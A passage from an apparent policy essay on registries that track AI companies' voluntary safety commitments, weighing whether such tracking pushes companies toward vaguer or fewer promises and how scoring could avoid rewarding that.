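The law does not make the White House accord or the Seoul commitments legally binding. It applies to a promise only if the company has put that promise in its framework, so each record should note whether the promise appears there. The federal government could weaken the law. Trump's administration ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws for a Justice Department litigation task force, according to Axios, and Congress has previously tried to override state rules.

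### Whether tracking leads companies to promise less

The most serious objection to a detailed registry is that companies would respond by making weaker promises. xAI attracted criticism because it had published a precise limit on lying, while a company with no limit would have escaped criticism. If an assessor were going to test every sentence, a company's lawyer would advise it to write "will aim to", the wording the White House used for the board committees. Anthropic wrote a thinner framework for California's law than the one it had adopted voluntarily.

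Weakening a commitment's wording can make it less effective even if nobody could have enforced the original. If Karnofsky is right that Anthropic's public goal drove its work against misuse, a weaker promise might have achieved less.

The registrar should not rank companies by the share of promises they keep, a common method that would make this worse. Suppose a company makes ten promises and keeps five, for a score of 50 per cent. If it makes only six the next year and keeps the same five, its score rises to 83 per cent although its conduct has not changed. The registrar could instead compare companies on a fixed list of subjects, such as testing, security and outside audits, and write "no commitment" wherever a company has promised nothing, so that dropping a promise would leave a visible gap.

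The status "not verifiable" would also reduce the advantage of vague wording. A company that "aims" to do something now gets much the same publicity as one that commits to do it by a certain date. If the registry showed the difference, customers and officials could give the first company less credit. This depends on their reading the registry, and companies could still all settle on equally vague language, leaving readers with no better company for comparison.

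Registrars could let companies state ambitious goals by listing these separately from commitments and not scoring them. Companies would be tempted to move everything difficult into the list of goals, but readers could see whether a commitment had become a goal by comparing each new text with the last one.

The objection is strongest for promises that would be very expensive to keep, such as stopping the development of a dangerous model. Tracking makes such a promise riskier for a company but no less expensive to keep, so many companies would probably drop it or never make it. People who had relied on it would then learn sooner that they needed a law or a contract instead. Companies gain much less from vague wording in promises that cost less to keep, such as naming an auditor or publishing a report, and the registrar can refuse to list a promise that has no date and no test.
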